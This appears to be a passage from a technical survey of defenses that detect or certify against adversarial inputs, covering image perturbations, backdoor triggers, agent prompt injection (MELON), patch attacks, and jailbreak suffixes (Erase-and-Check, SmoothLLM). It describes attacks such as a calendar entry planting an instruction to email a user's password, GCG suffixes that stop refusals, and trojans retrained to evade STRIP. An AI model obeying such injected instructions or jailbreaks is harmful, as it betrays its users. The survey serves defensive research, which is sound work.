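2. If the drift is at least 0.2, classify the noisy image and do nothing more.
3. If it is lower, treat the image as falsely stable. Take a few gradient steps that push its vector as far as possible from its present position, again changing no pixel by more than 4/255.
4. Combine the changes from the successive steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the result.

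Across the 16 datasets, the counterattack raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered it on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8%. With random noise of the same size instead, accuracy on attacked images was only 3.9%. Against attacks of up to 4/255, the counterattack needed more steps and raised accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6%. The drop in accuracy on clean images varied a lot between datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4%.

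Raising the threshold improves accuracy on attacked images but lowers it on clean ones. At 0.05, the method treated few images and classified only 4.6% of attacked images correctly. At 0.4, it classified 44.5% of attacked images correctly, but accuracy on clean images fell to 47.8%. Xing and colleagues chose 0.2 using only clean images.

*Beyond False Stability* kept the counterattack but changed the test for when to apply it, treating an image only if its drift under uniform noise of up to 24/255 is high. It uses the same test for noise anchoring, a defense that averages the vectors of ten noisy copies of an image and moves the original vector towards that average or beyond it. The table gives results for the eight datasets, on which undefended CLIP classified 76.1% of clean images correctly.

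| Treatment | Which images receive it | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack | All | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Counterattack | Low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Counterattack | High drift under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Noise anchoring | All | 55.2% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| Noise anchoring | High drift under strong noise | 72.9% | 72.6% | 72.8% |

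Almost all of the improvement comes from leaving clean images alone. The weak-noise switch sent more than 25% of clean images for treatment, and the strong-noise switch sent 9.7%. According to the paper's summary, noise anchoring raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 73.2%, but the detailed results list those figures, within rounding, for another defense. That defense adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image and combines predictions from several altered views, and the gain came from adding the drift-controlled counterattack to it.

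The strong-noise threshold was chosen to maximise average accuracy on clean and attacked images from the same eight datasets, which slightly favours the method. But the switch also raised the counterattack's average accuracy on ImageNet and its variants, from 56.1% to 66.2%. The average on the eight datasets stayed above 70% against three other attacks, including a Carlini–Wagner attack.

A switch that wrongly selects 9.7% of clean images would be a poor attack detector where attacks are rare. That error rate is much more tolerable when the switch only decides which images get extra processing, because a clean image selected by mistake still receives a label, often the right one.

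### Masking words in a text

Text has no equivalent of faint noise, so a defender must change whole words or characters. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and measures how far the vector for the whole text moves. The paper tests this on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or sort news by topic. The attacks replace words with near-synonyms or introduce misspellings until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

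The method first ranks the words by how strongly the classifier's error depends on them, which it estimates from gradients. It then masks each of the top 20 words separately and computes

s = 1 − cos(e, e′),

where e and e′ are the text's vectors before and after masking. A value of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Finally, a small neural network reads the sequence of sensitivities and importance scores in word order and decides whether the text is an attack. Tuck and Verma train this network on examples of both kinds, so unlike feature squeezing, the method needs a collection of attacks.

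Mean sensitivity was 0.014 for ordinary texts and 0.028 for manipulated ones, averaged over three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers. Across all the ways of choosing words, manipulated texts were 1.89 times as sensitive as ordinary ones. They were more sensitive in 88.9% of the experiments.

Choosing the words at random gave a ratio of 1.88, almost the same as the 1.93 for the most important words. The instability therefore isn't confined to the words the attacker altered, and the whole text's vector seems easier to move. This result fits the boundary argument better than the image results do, since word-substitution attacks commonly stop as soon as the label changes.

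The choice of words did, however, make a large difference to detection accuracy, which averaged about 89% across the 18 combinations with gradient-ranked words and about 78% with random ones. Part of that gap may be unrelated to stability, because the neural network also receives the importance scores, which carry information when they come from gradients but are all set to 1 for randomly chosen words.

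The averages range widely, from 75.5% to 96.8% with gradient ranking. An earlier detector, which measures how sharply the classifier's error can rise around an input, did better than GPS on most of the synonym attacks on Yelp reviews. GPS also did worse on some attacks it was not trained on. When Tuck and Verma trained it on misspellings and tested it on one kind of word substitution, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.94 to 0.65. When they trained it on the substitutions and tested it on misspellings, the score rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. All of these tests used equal numbers of ordinary and manipulated texts and left out failed attacks.

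### Backdoors that hold the label still

The tests so far change details of the input while trying to preserve its content. A defender can instead destroy the content that should determine the answer. An ordinary input should then give a different result. If the result stays the same, something else in the input must be controlling it.

Unusually stable predictions can be a sign of a backdoor, also called a trojan. The attacker tampers with a model, for example by planting altered examples in its training data, so that it behaves normally until an image contains a secret trigger such as a small sticker. The model then gives the attacker's chosen label, whatever else is in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests for this by superimposing other images on the input and observing how much the predictions vary.

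They measure the variation with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which adds up over the probabilities p of all the classes. Suppose a classifier sees a photograph of a cat blended with one of a truck, and gives each class a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit. If the cat photograph carries a trigger for "aeroplane", the classifier may give that class 0.99 and another 0.01 whatever the defender blends in, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. STRIP averages over many blended copies and raises an alarm when the entropy is unusually low. For an ordinary adversarial example, the same blending would probably destroy the manipulation along with the content, and the entropy would give no warning.

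Low entropy is a sign of manipulation only if the trigger overrides any picture and the attacker has not trained the model to hide the sign. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found low entropy in an ordinary backdoored model, then retrained the model so that clean and triggered images had nearly identical entropy, while the trigger still worked about 95% of the time. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) also found nearly the same entropy with and without its trigger in a small test of 20 images, none of which STRIP flagged.

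### Tool calls that ignore the user

A prompt injection can be detected in a similar way when the model is an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as email or a bank account. An agent's next action should depend on what its user asked for. If an injection has taken control, the action depends mainly on the text that the agent has just read:

P(action | user's request, text read) ≈ P(action | text read).

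*MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) tests for this by running the agent a second time with a different request, which asks it to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's appointments, and a calendar entry contains hidden text telling the agent to email the user's password to a stranger. If the injection works, the agent sends the email in the original run and will probably send it again in the second. An agent that reads a harmless calendar has no reason to call a tool in the second run, so no tool call appears in both runs.

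The same injected tool call can occur at different times in the two runs, because the agent may finish the user's task first in the original run but starts on the injected task at once in the second. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the second run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It turns the calls into short descriptions, converts those into vectors and raises an alarm if any pair has a cosine similarity above 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the wording.

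Zhu and colleagues removed these choices one at a time, and each removal let more attacks succeed. With the full method, the most effective of their four attacks on an agent using GPT-4o succeeded in 0.95% of attempts. This rose to 1.75% without the stored calls, and to 2.70% when the user's request was deleted instead of replaced. It rose to 17.33% when the method compared whole responses, including the text around the tool calls, because the text differed even when the agent carried out the same injected task.

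Many injections fail to distract an agent from its user's real request, and MELON allows these harmless runs to continue. A simpler detector that raised an alarm whenever the second run called any tool would interrupt them.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 attack cases involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of the four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 80% to 68%, and its second run roughly doubled the number of model calls.

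The test flagged nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors. That is reasonable for an unknown website, but a user whose own to-do list triggered the alarm would consider it an error. The agent's actions in such a task depend on the text it reads, so this test cannot distinguish a legitimate list from an injection.

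In tests of the most elaborate attack, MELON missed 66 cases across three models. In 48, the injection achieved its aim through the agent's words, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten, the original run reused information that was already available, while the second run called a tool to fetch it again. In the remaining eight, the agent made up either the information it needed or a tool.

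The paper also proves a bound for a version that uses n different replacement requests and averages the similarities. Call the alarm threshold θ and the expected similarity for an attack μ. If μ exceeds θ and the comparisons are independent, the probability of missing the attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 requests, the bound on the chance of missing an attack is about 0.03%. But the bound applies only when μ is above the threshold θ. If an attacker can write an injection with μ below θ, extra requests make the detector more likely to miss it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers beat MELON in 76% of trials without knowing about the defense and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

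### Testing in both directions

The general warning sign is abnormal sensitivity, where an input moves too much or too little under a small change. A defender who doesn't know which to expect can measure how far ordinary inputs move under a given change and flag scores at both ends of the range. With a limit of 5% false positives, that might mean flagging the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. Each cutoff is then stricter than it would be in a one-sided test, so the two-sided test misses some attacks that a one-sided test in the right direction would have caught. The defender also has to measure the normal range separately for each strength of each change, since whether manipulated inputs move more or less than ordinary ones can depend on the strength, as it does in CLIP.

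## Transformations that are certain to remove the manipulation

If an attacker can change only one small area of an image, masking that whole area is certain to remove the manipulation. The defender doesn't know where the area is, but can make several masked copies of the image, with the masks placed so that at least one covers the area completely wherever it is. Noise, blur and compression may leave a manipulation working, and only experiments can show how often they remove it.

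In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels inside a small square to any values but can't change the rest of the image, as with a sticker on a road sign. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) tested such patches on an undefended classifier of handwritten digits. A 6×6 patch, about 5% of the image, made the classifier output a wrong label chosen in advance on 45% of images.

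### Why a successful patch causes a disagreement

Let x be the clean image, y its correct label and x′ the attacked version. The defender has a set of masks such that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. Write x_m for the image x with mask m over it, and suppose that the classifier labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly:

f(x_m) = y for every mask m.

The proof has four steps.

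1. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, some mask m* covers it.
2. The clean and attacked images differ only inside the patch, so under this mask they are the same picture: x′_m* = x_m*.
3. The classifier therefore gives the correct label for that copy: f(x′_m*) = y.
4. If f(x′) is wrong, it differs from f(x′_m*), and a defender who compares the two sees the disagreement.

Even if the attacker knows the classifier, the masks and the alarm rule, the attack either leaves the label correct or triggers the alarm.

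Two of the three premises behind the general test now follow from geometry. If the patch is no larger than the defender assumed, the mask destroys the manipulation and the attacker can't make it survive. The defender can check the third premise, that ordinary inputs stay stable, for one image at a time, but only if the correct label is known. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images for which the guarantee holds. This estimates how often the guarantee will hold in use, but it doesn't identify which new images the guarantee applies to.

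### Masks that cover every position

Take an image of 6×6 pixels and a patch of 2×2. Nine masks of 2×2, laid side by side, would cover every pixel but not every patch, since a patch in columns 2 and 3 would stick out from under two neighbouring masks. The masks have to overlap or be larger than the patch. Masks three columns wide, at columns 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, are enough:

| Columns of the patch | Columns of a mask that covers it |
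|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–3 |
| 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 3–4 | 3–5 |
| 4–5 | 3–5 |
| 5–6 | 4–6 |

The same three positions work for the rows, so nine 3×3 masks cover all 25 possible patches. Each mask hides a quarter of the image. With 2×2 masks, the defender would need 25 masks, each hiding only a ninth of the image.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give a general formula. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the step s between masks and the mask width m are

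s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

A 32×32 patch covers about 2% of a standard 224×224 ImageNet input and can be in any of 37,249 positions. With six masks in each direction, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide, so 36 masks cover every possible patch position, and each hides about 8% of the image. Using fewer masks saves computation, but each mask must be larger, so the classifier is more likely to get a masked copy wrong.

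### Detecting a patch and correcting the label

McCoyd and colleagues' defense, Minority Reports, only detects patches. Against a 5×5 patch, it moves a 7×7 mask across the picture one pixel at a time, which means 484 runs of the classifier for a 28×28 digit. Because the mask is two pixels wider than the patch, nine neighbouring mask positions cover any patch that is at least two pixels from the edge. (Closer to the edge there are fewer, unless the masks extend beyond the picture.)

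The extra positions help avoid false alarms, since the classifier often misclassifies a few masked copies of a clean image. For each 3×3 block of neighbouring positions, the defense drops the lowest confidence for a class and averages the other eight. If the average reaches a threshold, the block counts as a vote for that class. The defense raises an alarm if blocks vote for different classes. The guarantee holds if every block on the clean image votes for the correct class, because a patch then leaves at least one of those votes unchanged.

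On CIFAR-10, a high threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy (the share of clean images labeled correctly with no alarm) but only 43.8% certified accuracy. A low threshold raised certified accuracy to 77.6% but cut clean accuracy to 78.8%. The classifier alone was right on 92.5% of clean images, so at the low threshold the defense probably raised false alarms on more than one clean image in ten.

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, mask the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels. Their network computes each feature from a region of only 33×33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a limited number of features. If neighbouring features are s pixels apart, each region is r pixels wide and the patch is p pixels wide, a mask must be

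(p + r − 1) / s

features wide, rounded up. The network extracts the features once, and the defense then repeats only the cheap final step for each mask. It raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the original one with enough confidence.

On CIFAR-10, this method nearly matched Minority Reports with about a hundredth of the computation. On ImageNet, it certified 39.0% of images against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 60.9%. Ordinary classifiers get more than 80% right, but they combine information from the whole picture, so a patch could affect all their features.

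PatchCleanser also masks pixels, and it corrects the label. Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a photograph of a dog as "cat". In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each of 36 masks to a separate copy of the photograph, and the classifier labels 34 copies "cat", one "dog" and one "fox". The majority label may be wrong because most masks miss the patch, and an exception may be wrong because an attacker could have produced it on purpose. PatchCleanser therefore keeps the mask that gave "dog" in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. If every result is "dog", it returns that label. It tests the mask that gave "fox" the same way, and returns "cat" only if neither exception passes.

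This procedure always returns the correct label if the classifier is right on every copy of the clean image with two masks. There are three ways in which it could return a wrong one, and the condition rules out each of them:

- All first-round copies agree on a wrong label. This is impossible, because one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong exception passes the second round. This is impossible too, because one of the second masks covers the patch and breaks the agreement.
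- No exception passes and the majority is wrong. In that case the correct label was among the exceptions, and the mask that covered the patch would have passed the second round.

Checking the condition takes 666 runs per image, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks. In ordinary use, most clean images need only the first 36 runs, because the model makes the same prediction for all the copies.

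With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defense. It certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, and took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3%.

| Defense | What it masks | What it does | Certified on CIFAR-10 (2.4% patch) | Certified on ImageNet (2% patch) | Main cost |
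|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports | Pixels | Detects | 77.6% | 74.3% (later test) | One full run per mask |
| PatchGuard++ | Features | Detects | 76.3% | 39.0% | One feature extraction |
| PatchCleanser | Pixels, in two rounds | Corrects | 89.1% | 62.1% | One full run per mask, more if copies disagree |

Much of the difference between the three defenses comes from their use of different classifiers. Xiang and colleagues got the 74.3% by running Minority Reports with the same 36 masks and transformer as PatchCleanser. Xiang and Mittal's earlier claim that Minority Reports is computationally infeasible on ImageNet applies only if the mask moves one pixel at a time.

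Detection is easier to certify than correction because the classifier has to handle only one mask at a time. But when Xiang and colleagues set Minority Reports to a clean accuracy of about 84%, it also certified only about 60% of images. An attacker who can't cause a wrong label can still cause a disagreement in every image and set off the alarm every time. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with no human driver to take over when the alarm goes off.

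### Certified figures in 2025 and 2026

The basic guarantee fails if the classifier mislabels even one masked copy of an image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h speed-limit sign. The classifier labels the unmasked sign correctly but labels it "100 km/h" under some masks. An attacker can place the patch where one of those masks covers it and make the classifier label all the other copies "100 km/h" too. The copies then agree on the wrong label, so the defense raises no alert.

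Their detector, HiCert, flags an image if any masked copy disagrees with the original prediction, or if any copy agrees with confidence below a threshold τ. This second check extends the guarantee to clean images with wrong masked copies, as long as each wrong copy's confidence is below τ. If one of those masks covers the attacker's patch, that copy keeps its low confidence, and HiCert flags the image.

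On ImageNet with a 2% patch, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, from 9.1 for the best earlier detector. Every image that HiCert can certify and the basic rule can't has at least one masked copy that the model labels wrongly with low confidence. Under HiCert's rule, that copy triggers the alarm even if nobody has attacked the image, so the small gap doesn't mean that the detector leaves nearly all correctly labelled images alone. HiCert does guarantee that a patch can't switch this alarm off and still produce a wrong label. Raising τ certifies more images but causes more false alarms, and at τ = 1 the detector flags everything.

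The figures for correction have risen less. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MRCert* that PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser designed to be more efficient, certifies 63.5% of ImageNet images against a 16-pixel patch and 53.4% against a 32-pixel one. Their own method, MRCert, certifies fewer clean images (57.8% and 39.5%) but can also certify an image that an attacker has already altered.

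Earlier masking defenses provably can't certify an image whose label a patch has changed. Without the correct label, a defender could certify an incoming image only by checking that every copy with two masks gets the same label as the image itself. Suppose a clean image passes that check and a patch then changes its label. Masking the patch restores the original label, which differs from the attacked image's label, so the attacked image fails. MRCert avoids this problem by using up to four masks at once. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images that the classifier mislabeled because of a 16-pixel patch, while PatchCURE certified none. With a 32-pixel patch, MRCert certified 24.8%.

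*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with a single round of masks. The masks cover every patch position k times, usually six. If the masked copies disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the method returns that class, and otherwise it returns the majority. The paper's theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover each position k times, and don't prove that this rule always returns the correct label. For example, the six copies whose masks cover the patch may get the correct label, along with a seventh in which the patch is partly visible. If the other copies all agree on one wrong label and outnumber those seven, the rule returns the wrong label. The 75.5% is therefore not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

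### Deleting text instead of masking pixels

The same argument works for a jailbreak prompt made of a plain request followed by a suffix that stops the model from refusing. If the defender deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end one at a time, one of the shortened prompts will be the request without the suffix.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a procedure called Erase-and-Check. The procedure requires a safety filter, a separate model that labels a text harmful or safe.

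1. Pass the whole prompt to the filter.
2. Delete the last token and pass the remainder to the filter, then delete the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

Suppose a pupil sends the school's homework helper "Give me the answer key" followed by eight tokens of gibberish that make the filter miss the request. With d = 20, the eighth deletion leaves exactly "Give me the answer key". If the filter recognises that sentence, the procedure rejects the prompt, whatever the gibberish was.

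Write H(P) = 1 if the filter labels the prompt P harmful and 0 otherwise, and EC for the result of the whole procedure. The theorem is that, averaged over any set of harmful prompts,

E[EC(P + α)] ≥ E[H(P)] for every suffix α of at most d tokens.

The detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the same prompts without an attack, so the defender can measure this lower bound without building any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. With Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter, the certified rate was 92%. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on the 120 requests they had kept out of training and validation. With only 120 examples, the true miss rate could still be about 2.5%.

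The certified rate doesn't fall as d grows, but the risk of false alarms rises, because the filter checks more remainders and can wrongly flag any of them. For example, a teacher might write, "How can I cheat in an exam is what my pupils keep searching for, so what should I tell them?" Deleting the end of the message leaves only the question about cheating. Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data to teach it to accept them. With up to 30 deletions, the procedure accepted more than 97% of ordinary safe prompts with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT.

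The number of texts to check rises quickly if the added text may be anywhere in the prompt. The defender has to try deleting every run of up to d tokens if the added text is a single block, or every combination of up to d tokens if it is scattered. The table gives the number of texts for an attacked prompt of 40 tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens added | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
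| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 611 |
| Scattered | 6 | About 4.6 million |
| Scattered | 20 | About 619 billion |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking a safe prompt took 0.30 seconds for one block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. With Llama 2, they tested at most 12 tokens in a block and three scattered tokens.

Checking only some of the remainders left after erasing tokens from the end of a prompt is faster but gives up the guarantee. When optimised 20-token suffixes were added to harmful prompts, a DistilBERT filter that checked only the full prompt missed all of them. Checking a random 30% of the remainders as well raised detection above 90%, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. But these suffixes were optimised to fool the filter only on the full prompt. An attacker could also optimise them to fool it on the remainders,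 and only the remainder with the whole suffix erased is certain to be free of the attacker's influence.

### Size, position and a reliable model

Both guarantees depend on a limit that the defender chooses in advance. If the patch is larger than the masks allow for, or the suffix is longer than d tokens, no copy is certain to be clean. The defender can allow for larger patches, but the masks then hide more of the picture. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for patches of 64×64 pixels and 20.5% for patches of 112×112. The limit is easier to justify for a physical sticker, which becomes conspicuous as it gets larger, than for a prompt. The author of a jailbreak prompt doesn't need to hide the suffix, which can be longer than the request itself.

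The guarantee also depends on the attacker keeping to the expected shape and number of patches. When Xiang and colleagues extended their masks to cover any rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the picture, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. Against two separate square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. The method cannot protect against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, like the one on the lizard, because only a mask over the whole picture would remove it. Erase-and-Check likewise applies only to attacks that add text. A role-play story may not contain the plain request, in which case deleting text cannot recover it. Within these limits, Erase-and-Check needs no assumption about how a suffix works, whereas the certificate of SmoothLLM, a defense that votes over altered copies, requires the suffix to fail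 once enough of its characters change.

Finally, the model has to classify the image correctly from the clean part that remains. McCoyd and colleagues found their defense "extremely ineffective" unless they trained the classifier on partly covered images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) measures the effect of such training on a collection of German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With two ordinary classifiers, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of images. Training the classifiers on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

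The ordinary classifiers were also slightly less accurate with PatchCleanser than without it on images with real adversarial patches. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.8% for one classifier and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other, because they misread the masked signs. With mask-aware training, the same classifiers reached 80.9% and 85.7%.

For text, the guarantee depends on the filter. A filter that misses 8% of plain harmful requests gives no guarantee for those requests, and some of them may get through even without a suffix. The DistilBERT filter was trained and tested on requests from AdvBench, so its certified rate could be lower for other kinds of harmful requests.

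## Voting over altered copies of a prompt

Erase-and-Check certifies a prompt because one of its shortened copies is certain to be clean. A defender can also alter many copies at random and use the majority label, without knowing which copies are clean. Randomized smoothing does this for images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a version in which a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel, and the defense returns the most frequent label. Suppose the classifier gives this label with probability p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change to the image with Euclidean size below R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) can alter the majority label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and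 p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. (A change of size 1.0 could alter 100 pixel values by 25/255 each.) The guarantee holds for any classifier and any attack that stays below this size, but the defender has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling. On ImageNet, the method certified the correct label for 49% of images against changes of size up to 0.5, and labelled 67% of clean images correctly.

### SmoothLLM

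*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to jailbreak prompts. It is designed for the unreadable suffixes that a search program called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) produces. GCG uses about 256,000 model queries to build one suffix, but changing a few of the suffix's characters often stops it from working. SmoothLLM has five steps.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fraction q of the characters in each. The characters come from the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
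2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Pass each response to a judge, which labels it jailbroken or not jailbroken.
4. Take the majority label, counting a tie as not jailbroken.
5. Return a response chosen at random from those with the majority label.

The first step can use one of three kinds of change. Swaps replace scattered characters with random ones, insertions add random characters, and patches replace one continuous run of characters. Suppose the first step makes ten altered copies of the pupil's request for the answer key, including its gibberish suffix. If the homework helper refuses eight copies and gives the key for the other two, the pupil receives one of the eight refusals.

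The judge can be very simple, because it only has to distinguish refusals from other responses. For GCG, Robey and colleagues used a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any response without one of them as a jailbreak. Under this rule, all the answers to a harmless question count as jailbreaks, so the majority vote is "jailbroken" and the user receives one of those answers. For other attacks they used stronger judges, such as Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. A defender with a reliable judge of that kind could also skip the vote, apply the judge to the model's ordinary response, and withhold that response if it is harmful.

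### Results on models from 2023

Robey and colleagues tested the defense on GCG and on PAIR, which has a second language model write and revise the jailbreak prompt. The table shows attack success rates on a public collection of harmful requests, using ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed in each copy.

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
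|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B) | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The models all date from 2023, so the percentages don't describe current systems. GCG was the stronger attack on AdvBench, succeeding on 98% of requests with Vicuna and about half with Llama 2. Voting over more than six copies altered by swaps reduced both rates below 1%.

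A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability, did just as well as SmoothLLM against GCG and took much less computation. It reduced GCG's average success rate to 0.5%, compared with 0.75% for SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary language. It reduced PAIR's average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the filter reduced it to 36%. The paper's most prominent charts show larger reductions, but Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of N and q for those charts and plotted the best one.

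Changing more characters did not always help. With four copies or fewer, changing 20% sometimes gave a higher attack success rate than changing a smaller share. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the judge counted this reply as a jailbreak because it contained no refusal phrase.

Random changes also make ordinary questions harder to answer. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, using ten copies with 5% of characters swapped lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 62.1%. Patches lowered it less, to 70.3% with 20 copies. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options, ten copies with 5% swaps lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 23.2%, no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on this test as particularly close, which is true when 2% of characters change (31.4%)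 but not at 5%.

Another variant returns the model's response to the original prompt unless every copy was jailbroken. It matched the undefended model on a test of instruction-following and reportedly stopped about as many attacks as the standard version. The second result is hard to reconcile with the rule as written, because if a suffix works on the original prompt but fails on the copies, the rule would return the jailbroken response to the original prompt.

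The defense needs N model calls instead of one. On Vicuna, the running time rose only from 3.7 seconds with two copies to 4.2 seconds with ten, because a graphics processor can handle several copies at once. GCG took about 90 minutes to build a suffix on the same hardware, but an attacker can reuse a suffix that works, while the defender has to run all N calls for every prompt.

### From one altered copy to a majority

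SmoothLLM's certificate gives the probability that the vote stops an attack. It assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. The rest of the proof derives the probability from this assumption by counting.

Let the prompt have m characters, m_S of them in the suffix. A swap selects M = qm characters, rounded down. Write X for the number that fall in the suffix, and C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. Then

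P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

(Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) as the first factor, which is a slip.) Each selected character gets a random replacement from an alphabet of v characters. With probability 1/v this is the same character as before, so a selected character doesn't always change. The probability α that one altered copy stops the attack is therefore

α = Σ P(X = i) × P(at least k of the i replacements differ from the originals),

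summed over every i from k upwards. The copies are independent, and the defense succeeds if at least half of them stop the attack:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to t = N.

| Chance α that one copy stops the attack | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

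Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With ten copies, the chance of stopping the attack is 95% if α is 0.7 and 15% if α is 0.3. When most copies remain jailbroken, adding more makes the defense worse. Two copies do surprisingly well in that case because a single refusal produces a tie, which counts in the defender's favor.

The fraction of characters changed can matter more than the number of copies. Robey and colleagues' prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose such a suffix is 5-unstable. With q = 5%, eight characters are selected in each copy, α is 0.51, and ten copies stop the attack 66% of the time. With q = 10%, 16 are selected and α is 0.99, so even one copy would nearly always be enough. However, the higher q also makes the prompt harder to read.

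This certificate is much weaker than the one for images, where Cohen and colleagues' radius follows from how the classifier votes and holds for every attack within that radius. SmoothLLM's probability depends on the assumption that the suffix is k-unstable, and an operator can't know k for a suffix that nobody has tested. The proof also assumes that changes to the request itself make no difference, although k-instability is defined only for prompts whose request is intact.

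### Attacks that fade gradually

To see whether real jailbreaks are k-unstable, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed different numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts and measured how often the attacks still worked. They used the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and 500 harmful requests. The attack success rate didn't drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It fell exponentially and then levelled off. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted curve was

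attack success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of characters changed. The curve gives 31% with no changes, 15% with two, 4.4% with six and 2.0% with ten, and never goes below 1.3%.

Exponential decay would follow if a suffix depended on a few critical characters. If each change had the same independent probability p of hitting one, the attack would still work after k changes with probability (1 − p)^k. The fitted curve corresponds to a p of about 31%. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value, which makes sense for a prompt that persuades through its meaning. Success rates also fell more slowly with patches than with swaps, since a single run of consecutive changes can miss all the critical characters.

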